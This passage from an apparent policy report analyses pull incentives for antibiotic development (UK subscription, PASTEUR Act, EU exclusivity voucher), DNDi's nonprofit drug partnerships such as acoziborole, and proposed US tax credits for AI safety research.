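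For partly delinked rewards, Brassel and colleagues estimate $2.2 billion, while Outterson's newsletter gives $1.6 billion. The higher figure is a little over a third larger than the lower in both cases, so the stage of development probably explains this gap too.

Under a partly delinked reward, hospitals and insurers still pay for every dose. Outterson argues that earlier studies wrongly called such rewards cheaper because they left out those payments. The company also still has a reason to sell as much of the antibiotic as it can, which doctors trying to slow resistance want to avoid.

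### Why earlier estimates were near $1 billion

DRIVE-AB, a European research project, concluded in 2018 that a reward of $1 billion per new antibiotic would be enough. But its model allowed only $10 million for costs after approval, while a 2017 study by Adrian Towse and colleagues put them at $354 million. Using the higher figure would raise the required reward by up to $344 million. A company pays these costs only if the drug succeeds, so each extra dollar of them raises the required reward by at most about a dollar.

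Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2014, $1 billion to $1.4 billion, even though they required the company to expect a $100 million profit, an amount they acknowledged was arbitrary. In the invented example, that requirement alone adds more than $5 billion. Their estimate was still low partly because they left out early discovery research, where the chance of success is smallest and the wait is longest. They also assumed that the new drug would sell as well as daptomycin, the most successful antibiotic of the previous two decades.

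An older estimate, by Priya Sharma and Towse in 2011, is hard to compare with the others. They estimated that raising a project's value from $100 million to $200 million would take a reward of $1.9 billion over five years from Europe alone, on top of normal sales elsewhere.

Outterson adds that earlier studies, two of which he coauthored, were too optimistic about manufacturing costs, sales and the chance that a compound gets through laboratory research. His own ranges are wide because his results are sensitive to some of the same assumptions, above all the chance of success, peak sales and the share of research paid for by grants.

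### Estimates that rely on industry figures

Drug companies gain if governments think research costs a lot. Pfizer gave Outterson one of its internal financial models. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade group, commissioned and paid for the report by Brassel and colleagues.

Outterson replies that only his university's sabbatical program funded his work, and that he made every decision in the model himself. He published the data and the spreadsheet, so a critic who thinks a cost is too high can change it and see how the result changes. Brassel and colleagues add that he exhaustively reviewed estimates of cost and success.

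These are good but incomplete answers to a charge of bias. Anyone can check the arithmetic in an open spreadsheet, but not whether companies spent what they reported. The bankruptcies of antibiotic companies are stronger evidence because they do not depend on cost estimates. They show that the returns were too low for those companies, but not by how much.

A government could avoid relying on company figures by offering a modest reward and raising it if too few companies respond. But antibiotics take so long to develop that the government might wait many years to learn that its first offer was too small. Companies that expected a higher offer would also have reason to wait for it.

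Outterson calculates the reward that would make companies willing to develop an antibiotic. Neither that figure nor the other estimates measure what the drug is worth to the public. A drug that saves many lives could be worth far more than $4.2 billion, and one that duplicates existing drugs could be worth far less, so a government also needs a way to score each drug's public value.

### The UK subscription

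England began the first fully delinked pilot in 2020. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost, ran it with NHS England, the public health service. They chose two antibiotics for severe infections that resist the last line of treatment. The annual fee could not exceed £10 million per drug.

The pilot first used points to decide which drugs were eligible. Unmet medical need accounted for 55% of the points, with England's needs counting for more than the world's. Novelty accounted for 17%, and most of the remaining points depended on reliable supply, careful use and monitoring of resistance.

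NICE then tried to estimate how much health each drug would bring to the whole population, which took a lot of work and left a great deal of uncertainty. Brassel and colleagues recommend a simpler points system for now, based on five benefits that ordinary assessments tend to miss:

- **Spectrum:** a drug that kills only the intended bacteria does less to breed resistance in others.
- **Transmission:** curing one patient can keep the infection from reaching the next.
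- **Enablement:** surgeons and cancer doctors can treat patients more safely.
- **Diversity:** having more drugs to choose from slows resistance to each of them.
- **Insurance:** a drug held in reserve is there if an outbreak comes.

Adding up the five scores would exaggerate some drugs' value. A drug that hospitals keep in reserve provides insurance, for example, but does little to stop transmission because few patients take it. Brassel and colleagues therefore want NICE and the company to agree on how doctors will use the drug before anyone scores it.

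NHS England regarded £10 million a year as England's fair share of a global reward. Brassel and colleagues calculate shares of the $4.2 billion by national income and get a higher figure for the UK as a whole.

| Who pays | UK share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| G7 countries only | £23 million a year | $2.3 billion over ten years |
| G20 countries and the rest of the EU | £12.4 million a year | $1.19 billion over ten years |

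The pilot's fee alone could hardly change an investment decision. Ten annual payments of £10 million are worth about £61 million on the day of approval at a 10% cost of capital. They are worth £1.2 million to a company starting the hypothetical project, which is ten years from approval and has a 5% chance of success. For a drug five years from approval with a 30% chance, they are worth about £11 million, which might help a developer raise money but would pay for only a small part of its trials.

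### What the PASTEUR Act would pay

A US subscription could be far larger. Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times, but as of February 2026 it had never received a floor vote, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. The current version offers $6 billion, down from the $11 billion that Pink Sheet's *‘A Game Changer’* reports for an earlier version.

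Five House members introduced the latest version, the U.S. Congress's *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026), on February 4, and it went to two committees. A bipartisan group of five senators announced a Senate version in June, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *The PASTEUR Act (S.4875)* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

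Under the House text, the health secretary could sign contracts worth $75 million to $300 million a year. The contracts would last ten years, or until a generic version goes on sale. The government would subtract the drug's US sales from each payment. A company with a $100 million contract and $30 million in sales would get $70 million from the government, so its total would still be $100 million.

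Because of that deduction, the company gains nothing by selling more doses until sales exceed the contract amount. This removes the pressure to overuse the drug, but also the company's usual reason to make sure patients who need it can get it. The contract therefore requires the company to keep the drug available and to manufacture enough of it. The company also has to supply the drug to the makers of the laboratory tests that many hospitals lacked for earlier antibiotics. The government could stop paying a company that withdrew the drug or neglected the studies the FDA required.

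At a 10% cost of capital, the largest contract is worth $1.8 billion on the day of approval, before the deduction for sales. That covers almost 90% of the reward in the invented example. The smallest contract, at $460 million, covers less than a quarter.

The bill reserves up to 6.5% of the $6 billion for better use and monitoring of antibiotics. The rest would pay for one contract at the maximum and a few smaller ones, or seven at the minimum, though the deduction for sales would let it cover somewhat more. A company starting research in 2027 could not be sure that any money would be left when its drug was ready.

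The first contracts might not pay for additional research either. A company may apply up to two years after the FDA approves its drug, so some of the money could go to drugs that were already on sale when the bill passed. The deadline excludes older drugs such as plazomicin.

Outterson judged the amounts in the 2021 version to be adequate if other wealthy countries paid their share. But he also wants governments to deduct from the reward any grants a company received for clinical development, which the House text does not do. The House text also does not require applicants to reveal their research costs, so officials would have no better information about those costs than Outterson had.

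The bill would award points for better results in patients, new ways of attacking bacteria and benefits to public health. The first drug for an untreated infection would score more than the second or third. Such judgments can be hard. For example, the FDA approved Merck's Recarbrio for resistant infections in 2019 and extended its use to children in 2025, but CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* reports that Merck then decided to stop selling it in the United States.

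Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, attributes Recarbrio's withdrawal to a market that pays little for drugs doctors hold in reserve. Spellberg, the Los Angeles physician who criticized public funding of redundant antibiotics, said the drug was never going to be used because it was too similar to others. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins said the withdrawal would matter most for hard-to-treat *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* infections. That suggests a modest contract might have been justified, but not one near the maximum.

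### Europe's exclusivity voucher

The European Union chose a reward that needs no budget. A company that develops a priority antibiotic will get a voucher for one more year of data exclusivity, during which generic manufacturers cannot rely on the original company's trial results. The company can use the voucher on the antibiotic or on another of its drugs, or sell it to another company.

EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on the rules in December 2025 (Council of the EU, *‘Pharma package’*, 2025). The governments formally adopted them on September 28, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, 2026), and Parliament approved them on November 25 (Europa Press, *La Eurocámara aprueba la reforma farmacéutica que reforzará el acceso*, 2026). The rules take effect after they are published in the EU's Official Journal.

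Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the conditions in the compromise text:

- The antibiotic must attack bacteria that resist several drugs and offer a significant benefit against resistance. It must also work in a new way, or contain a new active substance for a serious infection.
- The company must show that it can supply the EU, and disclose any direct funding it received for the research.
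- A company can sell the voucher once, and the price becomes public.
- The buyer must use it in the fifth or sixth year of its drug's data exclusivity, so generic manufacturers get several years' notice.
- If the voucher goes to another drug, that drug's EU sales must not have exceeded €490 million in any of its first four years on the market.
- The program ends after five vouchers or 15 years, whichever comes first.

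The sales limit protects health budgets but reduces the reward. Take a drug with sales of €490 million a year and a 60% profit margin. If generics would otherwise have taken all its sales, an extra year of protection is worth €294 million in profit. The buyer earns this about four years after using the voucher, so at a 10% cost of capital it would pay at most €200 million for the voucher. Brassel and colleagues estimate the EU's share of a reward paid by the G20 and the rest of the EU at €901 million over ten years, which is worth about €550 million on the day of approval. The voucher would cover little more than a third of that €550 million.

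A buyer might pay more for a drug whose sales keep growing after the fourth year, because later sales don't count toward the limit. It would pay nothing to extend the exclusivity of a drug whose patent would outlast the extension. The buyer will also want to keep part of the gain, as with priority review vouchers.

The EU's limit of five vouchers avoids the oversupply that lowered the price of US vouchers, but it makes the reward less certain for companies doing early-stage research, because others may claim all five first.

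The voucher does little to keep the antibiotic on sale. The European Commission can revoke it if the company fails to meet a request for supply, but only until the company sells the voucher. Parliament wanted stronger supply duties but did not get them. EU countries may also sign joint subscriptions for antibiotics, under which companies deliver agreed quantities and receive payments at least partly independent of sales. These would give the company a continuing reason to supply the drug, but no country has to take part.

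### Why each country would rather let others pay

An antibiotic that one country pays for can treat patients everywhere, and slowing the spread of resistant bacteria also benefits neighboring countries. A company needs a certain total reward, regardless of which governments provide it. Each government therefore has reason to hold back, because its contribution will not bring about a new drug if the others pay too little and is not needed if they pay enough.

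The United States has the most influence because its share is so large. If only the other six G7 countries took part, their shares would total $1.9 billion, less than half of the $4.2 billion. By rough calculation, the UK pilot's fee and an EU voucher together provide less than a tenth of the $4.2 billion. Adding the largest possible PASTEUR contract would bring the total to about $3.4 billion, near the bottom of Outterson's range for full development.

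Pull incentives make it less risky for a government to go first, because one that promises to pay for a future antibiotic owes nothing if other governments stay out and nobody develops the drug. The risk is greater when a government pays for existing drugs, such as the two in the English pilot. Those payments may keep the drugs available and show that the government is serious, but they cannot prompt research that companies have already finished.

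Brassel and colleagues think it very unlikely that every G20 country will contribute. Nine of the 20 members are middle-income. The countries that do pay may want different drugs. Britain has few untreatable infections, so some British experts would reward safer versions of existing antibiotics, while countries with more resistance need entirely new ones. If each country sets its own criteria, a company may find that no single drug qualifies for enough of the rewards.

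A company can withhold its drug from countries that do not pay, as Cipla did when it withdrew plazomicin from the European approval process. This puts some pressure on those countries, but their patients go without the drug. The PASTEUR bill instead directs the health secretary to encourage other governments to offer similar payments, and lets the secretary ask a company for a plan to register its drug in countries that need it.

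The evidence on whether these rewards would increase research still consists mostly of forecasts. DRIVE-AB's model predicted that $1 billion per antibiotic, together with larger grants, would produce 18 additional drugs over three decades, but it relied on the low cost assumptions that Outterson criticized. In *Global Pull Incentives for Better Antibacterials*, Outterson and Rex (2023) comment on an article in which the pilot's organizers ask whether the UK program can restore the flow of new antibiotics. The pilot is a poor test of this because its fee was small and a project begun in response in 2020 would probably still be in development.

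A larger program would allow a better test well before it produced any drugs. Using Yin's approach to the Orphan Drug Act, researchers could compare new trials of qualifying antibiotics with trials of drugs for infections the program doesn't cover.

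## Nonprofit partnerships for neglected diseases

Tax credits, vouchers and antibiotic subscriptions let companies choose which drugs to develop. Governments and charities can instead pay a nonprofit to choose a drug and run its development. Such a nonprofit is called a product development partnership because it does most of the work through companies, universities and health ministries. A grant program such as CARB-X also chooses projects, but the companies that propose the projects own and run them.

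The Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) works on malaria, and the TB Alliance works on tuberculosis. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which had a share in the benznidazole voucher, covers sleeping sickness, leishmaniasis, Chagas disease and several others. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) and five public institutions founded DNDi in 2003. It publishes how much it has spent on individual drugs, which drug companies rarely do.

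### How a partnership develops a drug

A project begins with a target product profile, a description of the treatment that patients need. According to DNDi's *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access* (2019), the profile covers the disease, the patients, how well the drug must work, which side effects are acceptable, its shelf life, how patients take it and what it may cost. Companies write such profiles too, but DNDi starts from what patients and their health systems can use and afford. For a disease that affects remote villages, an effective injection might not meet the profile if it needs refrigeration.

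DNDi has no laboratories or factories of its own, so it looks for new drugs by testing compounds that companies already own. Eight companies joined a search, begun in 2015, for drugs against leishmaniasis and Chagas disease. By 2019 the search had found 13 promising groups of compounds, six of which had reached animal tests.

When a company licenses a compound to DNDi for a neglected disease, the rights usually have little or no commercial value. The exception is a drug that might earn a priority review voucher, in which case the company and DNDi negotiate shares of the proceeds according to what each has invested.

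Governments and charities pay for the research in advance, so DNDi does not have to recover its costs from sales. It contracts with companies and universities to improve compounds, and runs trials with hospitals and national disease programs. A scientific committee independent of DNDi's managers reviews the projects, and the board decides which to continue. Stopping a weak project should be easier for DNDi than it would have been for Achaogen, which depended on plazomicin. DNDi had 33 research projects in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

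The partnership can settle price and supply before anyone knows whether the drug will succeed. For the malaria combination ASAQ, Sanofi agreed at the outset to charge less than $1 for an adult's treatment and $0.50 for a child's, and not to patent it. Patients had received more than 500 million treatments by 2019. The WHO was also telling countries to switch to this type of drug, and large international funds could buy it, so low prices were only part of the reason for its wide use. DNDi handed its malaria work to MMV in 2015.

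### Why the company's forecast matters less

A government that offers a tax credit can't easily check whether a company would have done the research anyway. A partnership's funders depend much less on the company's word, because the partnership chose the project. A company that licenses a compound to the partnership for almost nothing probably had no plans to develop it for that disease. The low price is better evidence of the company's plans than a forecast it wrote to win a subsidy.

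Partnerships may still fund research that would have happened anyway. One charity's grant can replace another's, and a company that expected a voucher might have developed the drug itself. Funders also have to trust the partnership's staff to judge their own projects honestly, but staff who need another five years of funding may exaggerate the projects' prospects, as grant applicants do.

### Acoziborole, a single-dose cure for sleeping sickness

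Tsetse flies spread sleeping sickness in parts of Africa, and the disease is usually fatal without treatment. Twenty years ago, the main drug for its late stage was an arsenic compound that killed one patient in 20. DNDi and its partners introduced a safer combination in 2009, but patients needed infusions in a hospital. Fexinidazole, which received a favorable opinion from European regulators in 2018, replaced the infusions with tablets, though patients still had to take them in a hospital.

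Acoziborole began in the compound library of Anacor, a small Californian company, where researchers identified a promising prototype in 2009. As *New Drugs for Human African Trypanosomiasis* describes, DNDi selected this family of compounds and hired another company, Scynexis, to make variants. The variants had to kill the parasite, reach the brain and stay there long enough to cure the late stage of the disease. DNDi later ran the main trial, while Sanofi took the drug through the approval process (MSF South Asia's *Breakthrough sleeping sickness drug approved for DNDi*).

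The trial took place at ten hospitals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea. Patients aged 15 or older swallowed three tablets once, stayed in the hospital for about two weeks and returned for checks over 18 months (*Efficacy and safety of acoziborole in patients with human African trypanosomiasis*). The European Medicines Agency reports that treatment succeeded in 159 of 167 late-stage patients (95%) and in all 41 at earlier stages (*New single-dose oral treatment for human African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness)*). Given the sample size, the true late-stage success rate is probably between 91% and 98%.

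All 208 patients received acoziborole, so the trial had no control group. Because the disease usually kills untreated patients, a 95% success rate is strong evidence that the drug works, but the trial can't show whether it works better than fexinidazole. Acoziborole's clearest advantage is that patients need neither a hospital stay nor a lumbar puncture to determine the stage of their disease.

In February 2026 an EMA committee gave a positive opinion on acoziborole, a sleeping sickness drug, for patients aged 12 or older who weigh at least 40 kg. The opinion covers use outside the European Union, and each African country must also register the drug. The DRC, which had 61% of reported cases in the last five years, registered it in June. In November, 150 health workers in two of its provinces completed training for the rollout, according to allAfrica's *150 prestataires de santé formés au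 déploiement d'un nouveau traitement* (2026). Sanofi will donate the drug to the WHO (RTTNews' *Sanofi's Acoziborole Receives Positive CHMP Opinion for Sleeping Sickness Treatment*).

Some patients still can't use acoziborole. DNDi finished enrolling 35 younger children in a separate trial in March 2025. Kaiser (2026), in *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, reports that in the laboratory the drug killed the parasite that causes the rarer East African form of the disease, and expects it to work in patients too.

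Sales of acoziborole could hardly have paid for its development. DNDi put its own spending at about €58 million, and countries reported only 600 cases of this form of the disease in 2024. If 600 patients a year bought the drug for ten years, each would have to pay almost €10,000 to cover that spending, before any manufacturing costs or interest. The drug is also meant to eliminate the disease, which would eliminate its market.

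### What a new drug costs DNDi

| Stage | Fexinidazole | Acoziborole |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory work | €7.2 million | €22.6 million |
| Phase I | €4.4 million | €5.2 million |
| Phases II and III, and registration | €43.8 million | €30 million (projected in 2019) |
| Total | €55 million | €58 million |

DNDi's estimate of the cost of developing a new chemical entity has risen with experience. *An Innovative Approach to R&D for neglected patients* (DNDi, 2014) put it at €30–40 million, not counting failures. By 2019 the range was €44–71 million.

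DNDi estimates that, including failures, it costs €60–190 million to develop a new chemical and €4–32 million to develop a treatment that combines or adapts existing drugs. It takes its success rates from a 2003 study: 70% in phase I, 50% in phase II, 65% in phase III and 95% at registration. At these rates, a candidate entering trials has about a 22% chance of approval, so an average of 4.63 candidates must enter trials for each approval.

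The €60 million looks too low. DNDi's cheapest case is €4 million for phase I and €30 million for everything after it. Suppose phase II takes €10 million of the €30 million. The 2003 rates imply 3.24 candidates in phase II and 1.62 in phase III for each approval, so trials alone cost

4.63 × €4 million + 3.24 × €10 million + 1.62 × €20 million ≈ €83 million.

Laboratory work costs at least €10 million per compound. At the same study's 55% success rate for the last laboratory stage, a developer needs an average of 8.4 compounds for each approval. That adds €84 million and brings the total to €167 million, near the top of DNDi's range. This rough estimate overstates the cost of failures, since DNDi can stop a bad project before spending the full budget for a stage. But a developer would need unusual luck to spend only €60 million, and DNDi says fexinidazole had far fewer failures than average.

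### Why company costs are hard to compare

*Keeping the Promise* (2023), which argues for the partnerships, compares DNDi's cost of €60–190 million for a new drug with €1.2 billion for a private company. The larger figure comes from the DiMasi study, which covered very few rare-disease drugs. Published estimates of the cost of a new drug range from €40 million to €3.9 billion, according to Science|Business' *Call to disclose investment in clinical trials to combat high drug prices*, so the result of the comparison depends largely on which estimate is used.

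DNDi also has an easier task in some ways. Its trials can be small because existing treatments are poor, and they take place in countries where trials usually cost less. Drugs for infections also fail less often than most drugs. DNDi's record therefore doesn't suggest that a nonprofit could develop a cancer drug for €190 million.

DNDi hired the consultants Arthur D. Little to check its figures, and they called its methods robust. Their benchmarks suggest that research contractors would charge €34–62 million for similar phase II and III trials, compared with DNDi's €30–45 million. Most of DNDi's savings therefore seem to come from the kind of trials it runs rather than from being a nonprofit. A review that DNDi had not commissioned would be stronger evidence.

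The cost figures also leave out donated compounds, materials and staff time. DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* puts the companies' contributions at an average of 12.5% of DNDi's spending. In 2025 all partners, including universities and hospitals, declared contributions worth €16.3 million, equal to 31% of DNDi's spending that year. This total is incomplete because DNDi records only what partners agree to declare and auditors can check (DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026)).

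The totals also exclude early academic research and studies after registration. It is less clear whether they include overhead. The 2019 report describes the costs of individual drugs as direct expenses, but elsewhere says its cost ranges include management and indirect costs. If overhead is missing, adding it at the 2025 rate would raise the totals by a little under a fifth.

DNDi doesn't count the cost of capital, since donors pay in advance. But governments could have spent that money on something else, so a full comparison would include the cost of tying it up during development. In the DiMasi study, these forgone returns make up a little under half of the total cost. The €1.2 billion figure appears to exclude them.

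### Output, licenses and access

DNDi credits the partnerships together with more than 79 new medicines, vaccines and diagnostics since 2010. Like the count of orphan approvals, this total doesn't show what would have happened without the partnerships, and there is no comparison group of similar diseases without one. DNDi's own record is easier to judge. It had delivered eight treatments by 2019 and expected seven or eight more in 2020–2023, but had added five by December 2025, when its portfolio listed 13. One of the five is a second use for fexinidazole, and most of the 13 combine or reformulate older drugs.

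The TB Alliance's drug pretomanid shows how much work can remain once a drug exists. For tuberculosis that resists the standard drug rifampicin, the WHO recommends a six-month combination of pretomanid, bedaquiline, linezolid and moxifloxacin. The main evidence for this combination came from a trial that MSF ran at a cost of €33.9 million, according to allAfrica's *MSF Reveals Cost of Landmark TB Clinical Trial*. That is more than DNDi expected to spend on all of acoziborole's later trials, and the TB Alliance's own costs would not include the MSF trial.

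The combination also limits what the TB Alliance can promise patients about price, because they need all four drugs. The TB Alliance can negotiate a price for pretomanid when it licenses a manufacturer, but it can't do the same for bedaquiline, which came from Janssen.

DNDi had more control over ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug from the company Presidio. The Egyptian manufacturer Pharco agreed from the start to charge an affordable price and share its production process. Malaysia approved ravidasvir in 2021 for use with another drug, at $300–500 a course. When the project began, some countries were paying nearly $100,000 for existing treatments. Those treatments worked, so the project mainly addressed high prices rather than a lack of research.

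Giving up patents entirely can discourage investment in a drug. During the pandemic, DNDi joined COVID Moonshot, in which volunteer chemists designed antiviral compounds and published every result free of patents. Manufacturers and funders then hesitated to invest, because a competitor could patent a slightly altered version and take control. DNDi has since filed a narrow patent on one compound that grew out of the project, so that several manufacturers can make it under open licenses.

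### Dependence on a few donors

DNDi's policy is that no donor should provide more than 25% of its funding. In 2025 Britain's aid program provided 20.5%, two German ministries 15.4%, the charity Wellcome 9.5%, the European clinical trials partnership EDCTP 9.0% and the Gates Foundation 8.2%. Together they provided 63%. Funding for acoziborole was more concentrated, with the Gates Foundation paying for about half of the year's spending.

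DNDi's public funding fell by almost a quarter, from €40.6 million in 2024 to €31.0 million in 2025. Aid cuts explain only part of the fall, because DNDi records much of its grant income as it reaches agreed milestones, and it had completed several projects to improve access to treatments. The Gates Foundation also cut a grant for research on parasitic worms from $8.2 million to $2.0 million. DNDi lists the loss of donors first among its main risks, and says donors now favor health security and technology over neglected diseases.

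At the end of 2025, DNDi had €93 million in public and private contributions committed for later use. That would cover less than two years' spending at the 2025 rate, while the drug acoziborole took 17 years to get from prototype to European regulators' opinion. Donors also attach more conditions than they used to. DNDi could spend 44% of its 2025 donor funding as it chose, compared with 54% of all its donor funding since 2004. Earmarked money makes it harder to stop a weak project, because the donor may not let DNDi spend the remaining money on a better one.

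DNDi's share of the priority review voucher for fexinidazole was worth €39 million, about 70% of what it had spent developing the drug. The last €28.3 million arrived in February 2025. Unlike Knight's shareholders in the Impavido case, DNDi is a charitable foundation that exists to develop drugs for neglected patients.

### Choosing projects without a market price

A company normally drops a drug that it expects to lose money. DNDi says it drops projects only for scientific reasons, and counts this as a source of efficiency. But this also means that DNDi can't rely on expected sales to tell when the same money would do more good elsewhere. Acoziborole may have been an excellent choice, since eliminating sleeping sickness would protect future generations. Deciding whether it was requires judging the health benefits, and staff committed to a disease are unlikely to conclude that another partnership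 deserves the money more. Donors would have to compare the expected health gains across partnerships themselves.

Partnerships also need companies for compounds and manufacturing. Many large companies have left infectious disease research for more profitable markets, and others have outsourced work they used to do themselves. DNDi and MMV have begun to share their expertise in winning approval for drugs, which saves money but does not replace a company's chemists or production lines. As of 2019, five companies had provided 90% of the donated industry support in DNDi's audited figures. If one of them left, DNDi would have to find another donor or pay for that support itself.

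## Proposals for an AI safety research credit

DNDi, a nonprofit, chooses which projects to fund with its donors' money. The two main US proposals to subsidize AI safety research would leave that choice to AI companies and pay them through the tax code. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a credit for research alone. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan also applies to buyers of AI systems and to developers whose systems turn out to be unsafe.

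Both proposals take politics into account. When ARI began lobbying Republicans in March 2025, Axios reported that lawmakers would probably find a financial incentive easier to accept than new rules for the industry. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making work on more powerful systems unprofitable, so supporting it doesn't mean slowing American companies in a race with China.

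### ARI's 25% credit

ARI would give developers a credit of 25% of their qualifying research, the same rate as the current orphan drug credit, on four conditions:

- The research falls into one of eight areas: security, alignment with human values, transparency, governance, data privacy, robustness and fail-safes, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI.
- The company spends more on such research than it did the year before.
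- It publishes the findings, leaving out details that would create a security risk.
- It maintains a public policy on how it assesses risks and responds to incidents.

The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit and could consult other agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The credit would expire after ten years, which ARI considers long enough for companies to plan and short enough for Congress to review the results.

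The eight areas include a lot of ordinary product work. Even without a credit, a company that sells a coding assistant will study how programmers use it, and it has legal and commercial reasons to protect its customers' data. The orphan credit is much narrower, since it covers only clinical trials of drugs the FDA has already designated.

The public policy would also change little at the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies, according to Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the plan.

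### A $10 million credit or a $2.1 million exemption

Haykel illustrates the credit with an invented developer, Matrix, which has $1 billion in pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. At the 25% rate, the credit is $10 million. Haykel describes this $10 million as the portion of Matrix's income that is exempt from tax, but a credit reduces the tax owed rather than the income that is taxed.

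At the federal corporate rate of 21%, Matrix would owe $210 million without any incentive. Exempting $10 million of its income would lower the bill to $207.9 million, a saving of $2.1 million. A true credit of $10 million would lower the bill to $200 million.

The exemption is therefore worth about 5% of what Matrix spends, not 25%. In the first section's example, a 25% credit turned a safety team's $2 million loss into a small gain, but with the exemption the company would still lose about $1.5 million. ARI mentions only a credit in its memo, so it probably wants one, but a bill would have to specify a credit or an exemption.

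A LessWrong post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, sketches a deduction instead of a credit. A company could deduct an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary from its taxable income, which would save it 10.5 cents per dollar of salary at a 21% tax rate. The post's author thought the idea had more problems than benefits so far.

None of these versions immediately helps a developer that is losing money and owes no tax. Haykel suggests in a footnote making the credit refundable, so that the government would pay it in cash, or letting the company transfer it to someone else. Either change would avoid a problem that startups have always had with the orphan credit.

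ARI also wants its credit to complement existing research incentives, but doesn't say whether a company could claim two credits for the same dollar. The general research credit pays up to 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. Drug companies have to choose between that credit and the orphan credit for each expense. If AI companies also had to choose, a company that already gets 14 cents on an extra dollar of research would gain only 11 cents by switching to ARI's credit.

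### Spending above last year's level

The orphan credit has no baseline, so it pays a share of the cost of every qualifying trial, including trials a company would have run anyway. ARI's second condition addresses this weakness. Haykel writes that the condition makes the credit reward new investment instead of subsidizing what companies already spend.

But the condition does this only if the credit applies to the increase alone, and in Haykel's example the 25% applies to the whole $40 million. Suppose Matrix spent $39 million the year before. It gets no credit if it spends $39 million again but gets $10 million if it spends $40 million, so spending the extra $1 million leaves it $9 million better off.

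The table shows what Matrix would save under each reading of the proposal.

| What the law rewards | Tax saved | Saved per extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| All $40 million, as a credit | $10 million | $10.00 |
| All $40 million, as an exemption | $2.1 million | $2.10 |
| The $1 million increase, as a credit | $250,000 | $0.25 |
| The $1 million increase, as an exemption | $52,500 | $0.05 |

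Paying only for the increase is much cheaper, but it causes a different problem when the baseline is last year's spending. Say Matrix plans to spend $40 million, $44 million and $48 million over three years. An extra $1 million in the second year raises that year's credit by $250,000, but it also raises the third year's baseline, so the third year's credit falls by $250,000. Matrix gains only the use of that money for a year. If Matrix instead spends the extra $1 million every year, it keeps the $250,000 but receives it only once.

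Congress could avoid this by fixing the baseline at what each company spent before the law passed. Every dollar spent above that level each year would then earn a 25-cent credit. But over ten years, a growing company's safety budget would probably pass a fixed baseline even without the credit, so more and more of the credit would be a windfall. A baseline set as a share of the company's total research budget might work better. It would also fit ARI's complaint about the balance between safety research and work on more powerful systems.

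Companies would have reason to understate any baseline. KPMG (2023) describes a biotechnology company that claimed the orphan credit for some of its trials and the general research credit for other work. The company left the orphan trials out of its average spending for the three previous years, which lowered the baseline for its general credit, and the IRS challenged the calculation. An AI company could similarly count work as safety research this year that it did not count last year.

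### Certified products and repayment after failures

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan has changed since their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. The draft's abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), lists a research credit, a credit for buyers of safe AI, escalating tax penalties and the use of penalty revenue for public safety research. The published article's abstract leaves out the escalating penalties. The plan would now fund public safety work by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

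According to Narotzki, the draft's research incentives cover alignment, testing against malicious attacks, work on how models reach their decisions, and training staff in secure design. Besides credits, companies could get faster tax deductions and direct subsidies.

Arbel suggests giving buyers a tax credit of, say, 10% on each token, the unit of text by which AI companies usually charge. To qualify, the service would need a certificate showing, for example, that it resists manipulation by users and has safeguards against misuse. He models the credit on US tax relief for energy-efficient products, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign what they sold to Americans. A buyers' credit could influence foreign AI developers in the same way, unlike a credit for research in the United States.

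This part of the plan is a pull incentive, because a developer benefits only if its product passes. Its cost to the government depends on sales, not on how much developers spend on research to earn their certificates. If certified services sold for $10 billion a year, a 10% credit would cost $1 billion a year. The credit works only if some products fail. If every major model qualified, buyers would have no reason to switch, and the whole $1 billion would be a windfall.

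Economists have proposed recovering orphan drug credits when a drug earns more than expected. Under the AI draft's repayment rule, a developer would instead repay its tax benefits if its system later caused a significant safety failure. A company that claimed the credit for research it would have done anyway would keep the money as long as its system caused no such failure.

Repayment is also a weak deterrent by itself. Matrix could lose only the credits it had received, and one year's credit is 1% of its annual income. A developer that had never claimed the credit would have nothing to repay, though the draft's tax surcharges could have applied to it. Public safety research that depends on these repayments would get money only after systems have failed.

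### No bill so far

Neither proposal appears to have become a bill. ARI wanted its credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation package, but Congress left it out of the law it passed that July. The law let companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately instead of over five years. This change applies equally to safety research and research on more powerful models, so it gives companies no reason to shift from one to the other.

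In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions about policy questions, noted that no tax incentive for AI security audits had gone beyond the proposal stage. Members of Congress have proposed tax credits for training workers in AI. One would cover 30% of an employer's training costs, up to $2,500 per employee each year, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

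Two other bills are closer to ARI's aims. The AI Grand Challenges Act, as described in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, would have the National Science Foundation award prizes of at least $1 million in fields that may include AI safety. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo annual independent audits, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If it passed, it would already require much of what ARI wants companies to do in return for the credit.

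### Why rich companies might respond to a small credit

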